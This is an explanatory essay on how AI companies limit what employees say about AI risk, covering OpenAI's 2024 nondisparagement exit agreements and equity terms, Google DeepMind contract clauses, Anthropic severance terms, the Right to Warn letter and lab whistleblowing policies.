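A company may find it harder to control talk about AI in general than about one product, because the broader subject comes up in every interview. Vishal Maini, a former communications officer at DeepMind, said in September 2026 that the lab had once barred public discussion of extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI could kill everyone.

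Such a ban can't have covered the lab's whole history. Shane Legg told an interviewer in 2011, a year after he co-founded DeepMind, that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". In 2022 eight members of the lab's alignment team, which works on getting AI to do what people intend, shared their views in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, a public response to a long list of reasons to expect catastrophe. If Maini's account is accurate, the ban probably applied only between those years, or only to press interviews and official statements and not to specialist forums.

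In May 2023 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and Altman signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Top AI researchers and CEOs warn against ‘risk of extinction’*, a news report from the time, reports that the statement was kept to 22 words to avoid disagreement among the signatories. Lila Ibrahim, a DeepMind executive, also signed (Fortune, 2026).

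The 2023 signatures may partly reflect a change in what DeepMind was willing to have its people say, and not only a change in what they believed. Legg was already worried in 2011, and if staff were under orders not to mention the danger, their silence in those years is poor evidence that they thought the risk was small.

Staff have since gone further than the statement. In *Notes from a talk originally given at my alma mater*, a DeepMind employee puts the chance of human extinction from AGI at 10% or more, and calls the figure a subjective gut feeling. So a complete ban of the kind Maini described can no longer be in force, at least for personal writing.

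Amanda Carl Pratt, who oversees DeepMind's official communications, described other priorities in Axios' *Communicator Spotlight* (2025). She said her team wanted the public to keep seeing the lab as the leader in science, where it is known for the protein-prediction system AlphaFold and a Nobel Prize. The team also wanted to help people understand AGI and how to build it responsibly, and she worried about hype in the industry. These priorities aren't dishonest, but they put the benefits first.

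Dex Hunter-Torricke, who helped write DeepMind's public messages in the years after ChatGPT appeared, came to think that this sort of emphasis misled people. He left in late 2025 to campaign for reining in the industry, and told TIME, "I only told half the story." As a campaigner, he has a reason to be hard on his old work, but his complaint is plausible because a communications team can leave out half of a subject without writing anything false.

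### Extinction warnings as an industry message

Some critics think AI executives play up the risks instead. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that executives talk about future catastrophe to draw attention away from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, and to suggest that only they can control such powerful systems. AlgorithmWatch points out that the nuclear industry, by contrast, always played down its catastrophic risks. It adds that AI executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 and then ignored it.

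Maini's account counts against the broadest version of this argument, because DeepMind would have had no reason to forbid extinction talk if it had always been good marketing. But a lab could discourage the subject while it seemed eccentric and take it up once politicians were drafting laws, so the account doesn't settle what the labs were doing in 2023. Signing the 22-word statement required little sacrifice by the standard of Toner's paper, since the statement named no company and committed nobody to delaying anything. OpenAI gave up a product when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which is better evidence that the company takes the danger seriously.

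By 2026 the labs' official language had become much more alarming. OpenAI quoted its chief scientist's call for "extreme caution" and promised to work toward international ways of deciding when AI development should slow or stop. In July, before OpenAI's statement, a well-known employee who posts as roon wrote that he would probably press a "magic button" for a coordinated global slowdown, according to Liron Shapira, who hosts a show about AI risk. Shapira thought OpenAI had until then been more reluctant to discuss such proposals than Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

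In September, when Anthropic researchers also made stark public statements about the danger, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, they will permanently lose control of it and most people could die, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). His warning was far grimmer than anything in Toner's paper, but he was describing a danger that every lab shares, while Toner had said that a particular OpenAI release set off a harmful race and that a competitor had behaved better. A company can easily tolerate a director who warns of a shared danger. We therefore can't infer from the tolerance for talk about doom in 2026 whether staff could criticise next month's launch.

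### The case for a single voice

Companies have good reasons to coordinate what they say. An employee usually knows only part of the story. Someone who tested a model for deception may not know what her colleagues found when they tested its hacking skills. If they all post on launch day, journalists may mistake this division of labour for a split in the company. Listed companies also have to consider securities rules on public statements.

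Researchers can also mislead people unintentionally. Many state a "p(doom)", their personal probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. As Axios points out, a figure of 10% can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, but most people would refuse to board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. A good communications officer would make the researcher explain what the number means, which would leave the public better informed.

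However, none of this requires all staff to give the same opinion. A company can ask them to keep a vulnerability secret, or to say which tests they worked on, and still let them say whether they thought a release was wise. An official message also isn't always more sober than what staff would say themselves; OpenAI's official line, for example, was "Welcome to the AGI era."

When technical staff repeat an agreed line, the main loss is that their agreement stops being informative. Suppose a researcher is twice as likely to call a model safe if it is safe than if it isn't. If five researchers reach that view separately, a listener should multiply her odds that the model is safe by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 32. If one researcher reaches it and four repeat him, she should only double them. If all five would have said it whatever the tests had found, she has learned nothing. Researchers at one company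 share data and assumptions, so even their honest opinions are never fully independent, but an agreed line removes whatever independence they had. The listener usually can't tell how the researchers came to agree, and the company gains from putting them forward because people assume they reached their views separately.

DeepMind's alignment team found a simple way around this in 2022. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* opens with a disclaimer that the views don't represent DeepMind as a whole, then uses tables to show how far its eight contributors agree or disagree with each argument, without naming who gave which answer. Readers can see where the team was divided, the disclaimer separates those opinions from company policy, and no contributor had to defend an unpopular answer to the press office.

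## OpenAI's exit agreements and equity terms

Publication review and agreed talking points do much less to restrict what people say after they resign. Until May 2024, OpenAI also asked departing staff to sign a contract promising never to criticise the company, and told them they could lose their vested equity if they refused. Kelsey Piper revealed this in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024), an article on the news site Vox, which published the documents in a follow-up.

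OpenAI employees had a lot of equity to lose. Their pay included a flat base salary of $300,000 and a yearly grant of around $500,000 in profit participation units, according to Business Insider. At those figures, the units made up more than 60% of an employee's pay.

### The 60-day condition

OpenAI's staff held their units through two holding companies, Aestas, LLC and Aestas Management Company, LLC. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) sets out the rules of the first. A quarter of a grant vested after one year, and the rest vested monthly over the next three years.

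At most companies an employee owns her equity outright once it has vested. An OpenAI employee could keep hers only if she signed a general release within 60 days of leaving, giving up any legal claims against the company and its other members. If she missed the deadline, the company would cancel all her units as of the day she left, and she would have to pay back any distributions she had received on them since.

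An employee who noticed this clause when she received her units couldn't have guessed that OpenAI's version would restrict what she said for the rest of her life. The clause appeared to require only a promise not to sue over past events.

The agreement allowed for that, because it required the release to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company". It also listed some rights that OpenAI could not ask her to give up, such as claims over anything the company did after she left, but the list did not include freedom to criticise OpenAI.

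She might have tried having her own lawyer write a plain waiver of claims and delivering it within the 60 days. She would have had a decent argument that this met the condition. But OpenAI could have said her version was not acceptable, and she would have been disputing this with most of her savings at stake.

### What the release contained

OpenAI (2024) sent departing staff a letter about final pay, health insurance and returning laptops. In it, OpenAI also told anyone with vested units that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep the units. Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, and Jason Kwon, then general counsel, signed the letter. The accompanying release had 25 numbered paragraphs and a signature line for Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer.

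A contract normally requires each side to give the other something of value, which lawyers call consideration. In the first paragraph of the release, OpenAI's consideration was letting the employee keep the units she had already vested. It offered no severance pay or new equity.

OpenAI could argue that the units had always depended on a release, so letting her keep them was worth something. That argument is reasonable for the waiver of claims, since the 60-day clause required one, but much weaker for the document's other promises, which the clause didn't mention.

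The most important of those promises, in paragraph 14, was that the employee would not make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to anyone, in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm" its reputation. Defamation law already covers damaging falsehoods, so adding "disparaging" and "derogatory" mainly extended the promise to true statements. The promise also protected OpenAI's officers, directors, employees and equity holders, and it had no end date.

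In the same paragraph she agreed not to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with investors, suppliers and current or prospective employees. Taken literally, this could stop her from advising a friend to turn down a job there. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treated it as a ban on anything that might damage OpenAI's finances. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that the wording was only meant to prevent people from stealing OpenAI's business relationships. His reading is more natural, but a former employee without a lawyer would have had trouble telling which reading OpenAI would adopt.

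Under paragraph 10, she had to keep the terms secret "now and forever". She could tell her lawyer, accountant, tax adviser and immediate family, but she was liable if any of them repeated the terms. As a result, job applicants and colleagues who were still vesting couldn't learn about the arrangement from people who had signed.

Even after she signed, OpenAI could recover her equity units, as well as damages and legal fees, if it later established that she had broken the agreement. Disputes would go to private arbitration in San Francisco, so the public might never hear about them.

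There were exceptions for complaints to government agencies, some labour rights and information about sexual harassment, but they would not have protected someone who wanted to write a newspaper essay about a premature release.

### OpenAI's other powers over equity

OpenAI had other powers over a former employee's units even if she signed on time. In some circumstances it could reduce a holding to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion". The agreement gave three grounds for doing this to vested units. Ceasing to work for OpenAI was not one of them, though it was a ground for removing someone as a member. Vox described the power more broadly, as covering anyone the company terminated.

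Two of the three conditions were technical, such as too many people having a stake in one holding. The third was more open to interpretation. It applied if there was "cause", or if OpenAI decided in good faith that someone's continued membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests. A prominent critic could reasonably worry about that wording. She could have challenged OpenAI's good faith, but only before an arbitrator.

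OpenAI could also force a former employee to sell her interest back at any time for cash at fair market value. This is far better than cancellation, but she would lose any later growth. OpenAI's valuation was $86 billion in February 2024, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). By August 2025 it was $500 billion, as Clark (2025) reported in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*. Even allowing for the new shares OpenAI issued in between, someone bought out at the earlier price would have missed most of the gain.

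Finally, holders couldn't transfer units without the company's consent. In practice, they had to wait for a tender offer to sell, and OpenAI's managing entity decided when to hold one, what price to set, how many units holders could sell and who could take part. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and now leads research at METR, wrote that the company had not let her donate her equity or give it to another employee.

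Anyone OpenAI excluded from tender offers would still own their units but could only wait for a share of the company's profits. OpenAI warned members on the first page of the same agreement that it might never make a profit.

### Seven days to sign

Vox obtained emails from the spring of 2024 between OpenAI and departing employees, whom it didn't name. Perhaps no single employee received every message, but together the emails show what someone could expect if she hesitated to sign.

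The equity agreement gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release, but the release itself became void if they didn't sign it within seven. When one employee asked for another week to review the documents, an OpenAI representative replied that the release "requires your signature within 7 days".

A second employee asked for two more weeks. OpenAI replied that not signing "could impact your equity", that this was true for everyone, and that "we're just doing things by the book". Vox asked employment law specialists about that claim, and one of them, the California attorney Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

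It's hard to think of a good reason for the seven-day deadline. OpenAI had already agreed to accept a release within 60 days, and a lifelong promise didn't need to be signed within a week. Seven days is also very little time to find a lawyer who understands profit participation units. An employee who wanted to sign after that would have needed OpenAI to send a new copy or extend the deadline, even though she had more than seven weeks left of her 60 days.

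Most people gave in and signed, according to Vox, but one man hired a lawyer and declined. OpenAI then sent him new papers in which it no longer threatened to cancel his units. Instead, it warned that if he didn't sign the release, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or other sales the company arranged.

The threat to exclude the man from tender offers was cleverer than a threat to cancel his equity. Cancelling equity that someone has earned looks like confiscation, and a court or arbitrator might well have refused to allow it, but OpenAI had plainly reserved the power to choose who could take part in a tender offer. The man would have kept every unit on paper with no way to turn any of them into money, and OpenAI could still have said truthfully that it had never taken anyone's equity.

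### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo, the OpenAI researcher who turned down the agreement in 2024, had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He told The New York Times that his vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million, which later accounts round up to nearly $2 million.

After a LessWrong user called simeon_c suggested that funders should compensate him, Kokotajlo wrote on the site that it was unclear how to value the units, but that they probably made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. If both of his figures are right, the family had about $2 million in total and expected to be left with about $300,000.

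He didn't yet have a particular criticism he was determined to publish. He wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI in future, but he wasn't sure what he would want to say and was a bit scared of media attention. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still applied, so he was paying only for the right to give his opinion of OpenAI based on public information.

Kokotajlo said he didn't know whether that was worth $1.7 million. Someone else in the discussion asked whether he could have done more good by signing and giving the money away. Another replied that a person who has signed a nondisparagement agreement with a major AI company probably shouldn't lead work on AI safety or policy, so signing could have kept him from the work he was best placed to do. This seems right for jobs that involve judging the company in public. A technical researcher who never comments on her former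 employer would give up much less by signing.

A third suggestion was to pay for a lawsuit instead of compensating people one at a time. A ruling that OpenAI couldn't take vested equity would have protected every former employee, including those who had never heard of a compensation fund. But someone would have had to sue, and OpenAI's release required disputes to go to arbitration, which doesn't normally set a public precedent.

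Kokotajlo could say publicly that he had refused to sign an agreement and what he expected to lose by refusing, whereas people who had signed were barred from acknowledging that their agreements existed.

### The disclosures of May 2024

Piper's first article appeared on Friday, May 17. Earlier that week, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike had resigned. Together they had led the team working on how to control AI much more capable than people. Leike's first public explanation was just "I resigned", and outsiders wondered why former staff said so little. Piper had seen the exit agreement and reported that it barred former staff from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging the agreement existed was a breach.

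After publication, an OpenAI spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to OpenAI thought this was a change of policy. When Piper asked whether it was, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

Altman apologised on Saturday. He wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", but acknowledged that earlier exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling it. He called this one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" while running OpenAI, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." He said the team had been fixing the paperwork for about a month and that former employees worried about an old agreement could contact him.

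That offer was inadequate. It required a former employee to approach the chief executive personally and ask for permission to criticise his company.

Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, told staff in a message leaked to Vox that the provision had been in place since 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. He took responsibility for the delay. The ban on criticism seems older than the equity threat. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* dates it to at least 2017, and someone who worked there that year said his exit agreement didn't threaten his equity because he had none.

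On Wednesday, May 22, Altman, Kwon and Lightcap answered questions about the agreements at OpenAI's weekly staff meeting, Bloomberg reported. Vox published its second article and the documents the same day. By that evening OpenAI had said it was removing nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former staff from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". It notified former employees of the change on Thursday.

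OpenAI went from a denial to a broad reversal in under a week. It had apparently known about the problem for a month by then, but it moved quickly only after Piper made the agreements public.

### What the executives knew

Altman's claim of ignorance is hard to reconcile with the documents. The Aestas agreement explicitly provided for cancelling a former employee's units, and he signed it three times, once for OpenAI's managing entity and twice on behalf of the members under a power of attorney.

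His signature doesn't prove that he read the whole agreement. The clause is on page 51 of a dense legal document, and chief executives sign many documents prepared by their lawyers. Even if he had read it, he wouldn't have learned about the ban on criticism from it, because the ban appeared only in the release. His words "this was happening" may refer to the way staff used the threat. But in the same post he wrote that the cancellation provision should never have been in any of OpenAI's documents, and he had signed one containing it 13 months earlier. OpenAI didn't answer when Vox asked whether his statement contradicted his signature.

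Kwon's position is weaker. The exit letter with his signature is short, and he was the company's top lawyer when he signed it. Perhaps he meant that the team had only recently realised how much the release demanded. Even so, he had repeatedly put his name to the condition that gave the release its force. [Lightcap's name was on the release itself, which contained both the ban on criticism and the secrecy clause.]

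The second set of papers reveals more than any of the signatures. Somebody at OpenAI, or a lawyer working for it, responded to a refusal by replacing one threat with another. Vox couldn't establish who had authorised this. Whoever did it had to think about what would still put pressure on a man who had hired a lawyer, so the new threat can't have been a line of boilerplate they overlooked.

### Whom OpenAI released

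Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI had reversed course and was releasing "a majority" of former staff from the clauses. In its message to them, OpenAI wrote that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not the recipient had signed the exit agreement.

OpenAI did not release former employees from mutual agreements, in which it had also promised not to disparage them. There is a fair reason to treat these separately, since releasing only the former employee would let her attack a company that still couldn't answer her, and OpenAI can't cancel its own promise without her consent. But it could have offered to release both sides. People who negotiate mutual terms are probably senior, so the exception may have kept some of the best-informed former staff quiet.

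The wording of the release emails also varied. OpenAI told some recipients that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. It told others that it was releasing them from the bans on criticism and on soliciting its staff, but didn't mention the secrecy clause. One man in the second group wanted to announce his release but realised he still wasn't allowed to reveal that the agreement had existed. He asked OpenAI's human resources department for permission and got it.

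The release Barnes had signed could be changed only in writing signed by both parties, but she had received an informal email, and she thought the email's legal status was unclear. A company can also change its mind after saying it doesn't intend to enforce a contract, although OpenAI would look very bad if it sued someone after such a public apology.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed non-disparagement agreements over the years, but found only five who had publicly reported being released. Its authors suspected that OpenAI hadn't written to everyone, and asked former staff who were free to criticise the company to say so. The more people did this, the easier it would be to see who might still be bound. The idea came from "warrant canaries", notices in which internet companies say they have received no secret government demand for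 data, and which they can quietly remove if they receive one.

Five is a poor measure of how many people OpenAI had released, because most people don't announce changes to their contracts, and some thought they couldn't. The estimate of 500 is also rough, since it came from an incomplete list of former staff, several of whom had never signed.

By her own account, Barnes signed the agreement assuming that it couldn't possibly cover true or reasonable criticism. She couldn't recall fear of a financial penalty ever affecting her decisions, and it had never occurred to her that OpenAI might take her equity or stop her from selling it. If the agreement influenced her, she thought it was because she wanted a reputation for keeping to what she had signed, so that labs would trust her with confidential information.

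Barnes is only one person, and she had sold all her equity the year before the disclosures. Someone who had just received the email about "your equity" would have found the risk harder to overlook. She still opposed nondisparagement clauses, but thought that confidentiality agreements and the labs' informal power over people's careers did more to suppress criticism.

### What "never cancelled" leaves out

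OpenAI's central defence, that it never took away anyone's vested equity, appears to be true. Vox had hundreds of pages of leaked documents and reported no case in which the company had done so. If OpenAI's statement is accurate, even Kokotajlo, who refused to sign and thought he had given up his units, still had them.

This settles whether OpenAI carried out its threat. It doesn't help the people who believed the threat and signed, since they kept their equity because they had given up their right to criticise. (Threats that nobody carries out can work very well.)

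In the first version of the statement, OpenAI promised not to cancel the equity of people who refused to sign, but the promise did not cover the many who had signed. Under their agreements, OpenAI could recover their units if they broke the terms. Its message of May 23 mostly fixed this by ruling out cancellation for everyone.

The statement's larger omission was whether former employees could sell their equity. OpenAI could have barred every critic from tender offers without making the statement false, because barring someone from a sale doesn't cancel their equity. When Vox asked about this, a spokesperson replied that former employees had "been eligible to sell at the same price regardless of where they work". That answer addresses people who had joined a competitor, but not those who had refused to sign the release, whom Vox had asked about.

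It wasn't fully reassuring about competitors either. Earlier tender offers had made it harder for former employees to take part and penalised those who joined rivals, according to *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* (Goldman, 2024). Both accounts can be true if the penalty limited how much people could sell rather than the price they received, though a former employee with $5 million in units would care about both.

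### Promises about tender offers

Goldman, citing CNBC, reports that in June 2024 OpenAI told employees it had changed its policy so that current and former staff could "participate equally" in its annual tender offers. This was the company's first commitment directly about sales, and it came at least about two weeks after the company dropped its threat to cancel units.

That summer, after whistleblowers had complained to the US securities regulator about OpenAI's agreements, US senators asked the company to remove any other provisions it could use to penalise staff who raised concerns in public. One example they gave was its power to stop employees from selling equity. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and had updated its documents. This reply did not directly address the senators' concern about sales.

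The December 2024 stock sale to SoftBank showed how OpenAI applied its new policy. SoftBank agreed to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock, while eligible holders had about $2 billion to sell. Each person could sell up to $10 million. If too many people wanted to sell, current employees had priority and could sell the full amount, but former employees were guaranteed sales of only $2 million each.

In the worst case, a former employee with $10 million of stock could have sold only a fifth of it while a colleague who had stayed sold everything. Still, a guaranteed $2 million is far better than being unable to sell, and it was more than Kokotajlo's entire reported holding. OpenAI based the difference on whether someone still worked there, and a company may reasonably want to favour the people it is trying to keep.

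Beyond that, competitors no longer seemed to be at a disadvantage. Goldman notes that Dario Amodei and two other Anthropic executives who left OpenAI in 2021 would apparently have qualified if they still held shares. Anthropic wouldn't comment on whether any of its staff were taking part. Former employees were also among the sellers in the $6 billion sale that Clark described in August 2025.

None of this reporting shows whether OpenAI has ever excluded a particular critic from a sale. Under the 2023 agreement it could choose who took part in each sale, and a policy of equal treatment is easier to withdraw than a right written into the contract. A former employee who still holds units and is considering criticising the company has to trust that OpenAI will keep inviting her to sell.

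## Terms at other labs and the changes since 2024

Some Google DeepMind staff in London have employment contracts that bar them from criticising Google even after they leave. They agreed to this when they joined, whereas OpenAI asked people to give up their right to criticise the company as they left. The Washington Post revealed the DeepMind restrictions on 3 November 2026. It had reviewed one contract and interviewed two current employees, who spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026).

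One contract shows that the clause exists, but not how common it is. Radar Digital notes that nobody has disclosed how many DeepMind employees it covers.

### The dispute at Google DeepMind

Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who had worked on making electricity grids more efficient, set off the dispute by ignoring the clause. She objected to Google's military work, mainly Project Nimbus (a cloud computing contract with Israel) and an April 2026 deal that lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose".

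*The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that Liguori first tried to persuade people inside the company. She wrote to her immediate colleagues, shared news articles on internal channels and asked to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting. By her account, a senior manager refused the request, and Google deleted links containing the word "genocide" under a rule against "aggressive language". She and more than 600 colleagues also petitioned Google's chief executive unsuccessfully against the Pentagon deal. She resigned on 20 October and spoke to the press. She told Breese that she had always been ready to lose her job over her activism, but that "being sued by Google is different".

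Her colleagues then checked their own contracts and found similar clauses, according to Ette Media's *Public still unaware of Google’s complicity* (2026). Some of them had apparently forgotten the clause or never noticed it, so it can't have been why they kept quiet before October. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens of employees then joined an internal discussion of the clause, and that some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*.

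A Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. Google also changed its contracts for new employees. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* makes it sound as if Google dropped the whole agreement for them, but Radar Digital reports that Google removed only the part that kept the ban in force after employees left. If Radar Digital is right, new employees still can't criticise Google while they work there.

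The employees also want Google to remove the clause from existing contracts, which seems reasonable. If Google does not intend to use it against former staff, the company would lose very little by giving it up. OpenAI released most of its former employees from similar promises within a week of the first press report. For now, someone who wants to publish an essay in 2030 would have to rely on what one Google executive told staff in 2026.

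One of the Post's anonymous sources argued that if Google can't enforce the clause, its purpose must be to intimidate people. This doesn't quite follow, because companies leave template terms in their contracts for years. Since November, though, Google can no longer claim it overlooked the old clauses, and the longer it keeps them, the more plausible intimidation becomes as the explanation.

Removing the clause would also achieve less than is suggested by some of the coverage, such as the A.V. Club's statement that researchers' contracts stop them sharing what they know about the dangers of AI. Researchers would still have to keep non-public information confidential, so they would gain only the freedom to criticise Google using public facts. Liguori's case shows that this freedom is worth having, because she worked on power grids and much of her criticism was about contracts that newspapers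 had already covered.

### Signing on arrival and signing on departure

The same sentence works quite differently in an employment contract and in an exit agreement.

A recruit doesn't yet know what she is promising to keep quiet about. She hasn't seen a rushed safety test or an alarming memo, and she probably expects to like the company, so she has little reason to risk goodwill by objecting to a clause about a dispute that may never happen. Someone who is leaving knows what she might want to say, so she is much more likely to read the document and show it to a lawyer.

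A recruit usually has less to lose by refusing than OpenAI's departing staff had, so OpenAI's arrangement was clearly worse in this respect. The recruit loses a job offer, but she has earned nothing yet and other labs may want her. OpenAI's departing staff risked most of what they had saved over several years.

However, a company that collects the promise when people join gets it from everyone, including those who later leave angry. Kokotajlo could decline to sign OpenAI's papers and then tell people he had declined. Liguori had already made her promise in 2023, so when she resigned she could only keep it or break it, and breaking a contract is more frightening than not signing one.

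The penalties differ too. OpenAI could have quietly punished a critic through her equity. Google's shares are publicly traded, so it would most likely have to bring a legal claim against Liguori, who would get a good deal of sympathy. This probably makes enforcement rare, though a researcher with a mortgage might not want to risk a lawsuit from a company worth around $3.5 trillion.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

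Anthropic had used nondisparagement terms both when staff joined and when they left. In the summer of 2024, soon after the OpenAI disclosures, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic, too, had asked people to sign nondisparagement agreements and keep them secret.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied on the forum that the company had included standard nondisparagement terms by default in its severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He wrote that Anthropic had come to think the practice conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since 1 June. It would not enforce old agreements against anyone who raised safety concerns. People who had signed were free to say so, and he regretted that some agreements had been unclear on this point.

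Habryka answered that the agreements he knew of were clear and explicitly forbade people from mentioning them. A former employee confirmed that theirs did. In a later reply, in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, McCandlish wrote that Anthropic was "not claiming" that it had never offered a confidential nondisparagement agreement. This was a grudging admission, and Habryka asked him again for a plain yes. McCandlish also wrote that Anthropic would continue to honour mutual agreements, the same exception that OpenAI had made.

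Anthropic's terms were much milder than OpenAI's, because an employee who refused to sign lost only severance pay. Someone with a start-up pointed out in the discussion that both of his template severance letters, one from an investor and one from a law firm, banned disparagement and included a secrecy clause. Anthropic may well have started from a similar template.

The secrecy is harder to excuse, because when a company keeps its nondisparagement agreements confidential, outsiders can't tell whose silence they should discount. The timing doesn't look good either. Anthropic started changing its paperwork two weeks after Piper's first article about OpenAI, when AI researchers were widely discussing the subject, but McCandlish explained the change publicly only after Habryka had brought it up.

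McCandlish's exception for safety also left people unsure whether they could criticise anything else. Anthropic did release the former employee in the discussion from the entire agreement, but that was one person, who had complained on a forum that Anthropic's leaders read.

Anthropic has since written the safety exception into its Responsible Scaling Policy, which extends it to job candidates as well as current and former employees. The company may still use nondisparagement clauses that cover other subjects.

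The difficult cases will be about what counts as a safety concern. Suppose a former Anthropic engineer made Liguori's complaint, that her employer was selling AI to an army with too few restrictions. She would say this was obviously a safety concern. Anthropic could reply that the policy covers catastrophic risks from its models, and that she was criticising its choice of customers. The policy doesn't define "safety concern" for this purpose, so a cautious person with a nondisparagement clause in her severance agreement might keep quiet.

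Anthropic can also change the policy. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission. Anthropic has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so people could see if the promise had been removed. A signed release would still protect a former employee with an old agreement better than the policy does.

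### The Right to Warn letter

All these changes fall within the first request of the June 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of its 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo and Hilton signed under their own names. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

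They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company won't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or retaliate against critics by interfering with their vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns about risk to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise such concerns with the public too, provided that they protect trade secrets.
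4. It won't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI responded that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial and pointed out that it already had an anonymous hotline. Google declined to comment. Neither company adopted the four principles as written.

The companies have moved furthest on the first request. OpenAI had dropped its standard nondisparagement clause a couple of weeks before the letter, Anthropic now exempts safety concerns, and Google has changed its terms for new staff. This was also the easiest request to grant, since a company can allow criticism without giving up any secrets.

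The fourth is far more demanding, because it would let an employee decide that the internal process had failed and then publish material that her employer considers confidential. She might be wrong about the danger or reveal a method that makes it worse, so a company that agreed to this in advance would be taking a real risk. OpenAI's current policy takes the opposite approach and treats leaks to the media as misconduct.

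The signatories had anticipated part of this objection. They accepted that people should use an adequate anonymous process first once one existed, and claimed the freedom to go to the public only until then. This is a sensible compromise, but much depends on whether the companies' internal channels are any good.

### What the labs have published about internal reporting

For a long time outsiders couldn't judge these channels, because almost none of the companies had published the rules. OpenAI released its policy in October 2024. In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin organisation that supports people who report wrongdoing at AI companies, began a campaign asking the others to do the same. The Information reported that one company, which it didn't name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter.

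Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), a November comparison of eight AI developers, recorded that Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy but planned to share more soon. Anthropic published one the following month. At that point Google DeepMind, xAI (Elon Musk's AI company), Meta and the French developer Mistral had published nothing or only fragments, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Google DeepMind's lack of a full public policy matters to the dispute in London because Google answered its critics there partly by pointing to its internal channels for safety concerns.

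Neither comparison includes Microsoft, and both cover only reporting policies, so they don't show whether xAI, Meta or Microsoft have their staff sign nondisparagement clauses. At least one of the three probably does, because these clauses are so common in American severance agreements, but that is a guess based on general corporate practice, not on any particular contract.

AIWI called Anthropic's policy partial because it covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic handles other misconduct under separate policies, which it had not published by then. A researcher who thinks her employer released a model too early could use this channel if the company had skipped a test that the Responsible Scaling Policy requires, but not if it had followed that policy and she thought the policy was too weak.

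OpenAI's whistleblower policy covers misconduct more generally. OpenAI updated it in 2026, and The Information reported the update under the headline "OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy".

Anthropic wrote its policy for employees and board members, though AIWI thought research partners and outside evaluators could use the reporting channel too. The channel allows anonymous reports through NAVEX, an outside platform. In the December 2025 version, reports went to the responsible scaling officer, Jared Kaplan, and complaints about him went to Anthropic's president.

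That second route was weak, since it sent a complaint about one senior executive to another. Anthropic posted a revised policy in March 2026 with more reporting channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Under the current Responsible Scaling Policy, staff can choose between the officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to him, and any complaint about the officer must go to at least one board member. This is better, although how much better depends on which board member receives the complaint. In 2024 the board's contact for these reports was Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister.

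The board also gets a quarterly update on all reports. If Anthropic confirms a report and finds that it involves a material safety risk, it has to tell the board promptly and "may" tell the public.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic fully protects an employee who criticises it in public. OpenAI mostly protects reports to the company or the authorities. Anthropic's promise about nondisparagement terms would cover an employee who wrote a newspaper essay about a premature release. But the company's promise to prevent retaliation is for people who report breaches internally, so her manager could still pass her over for promotion.

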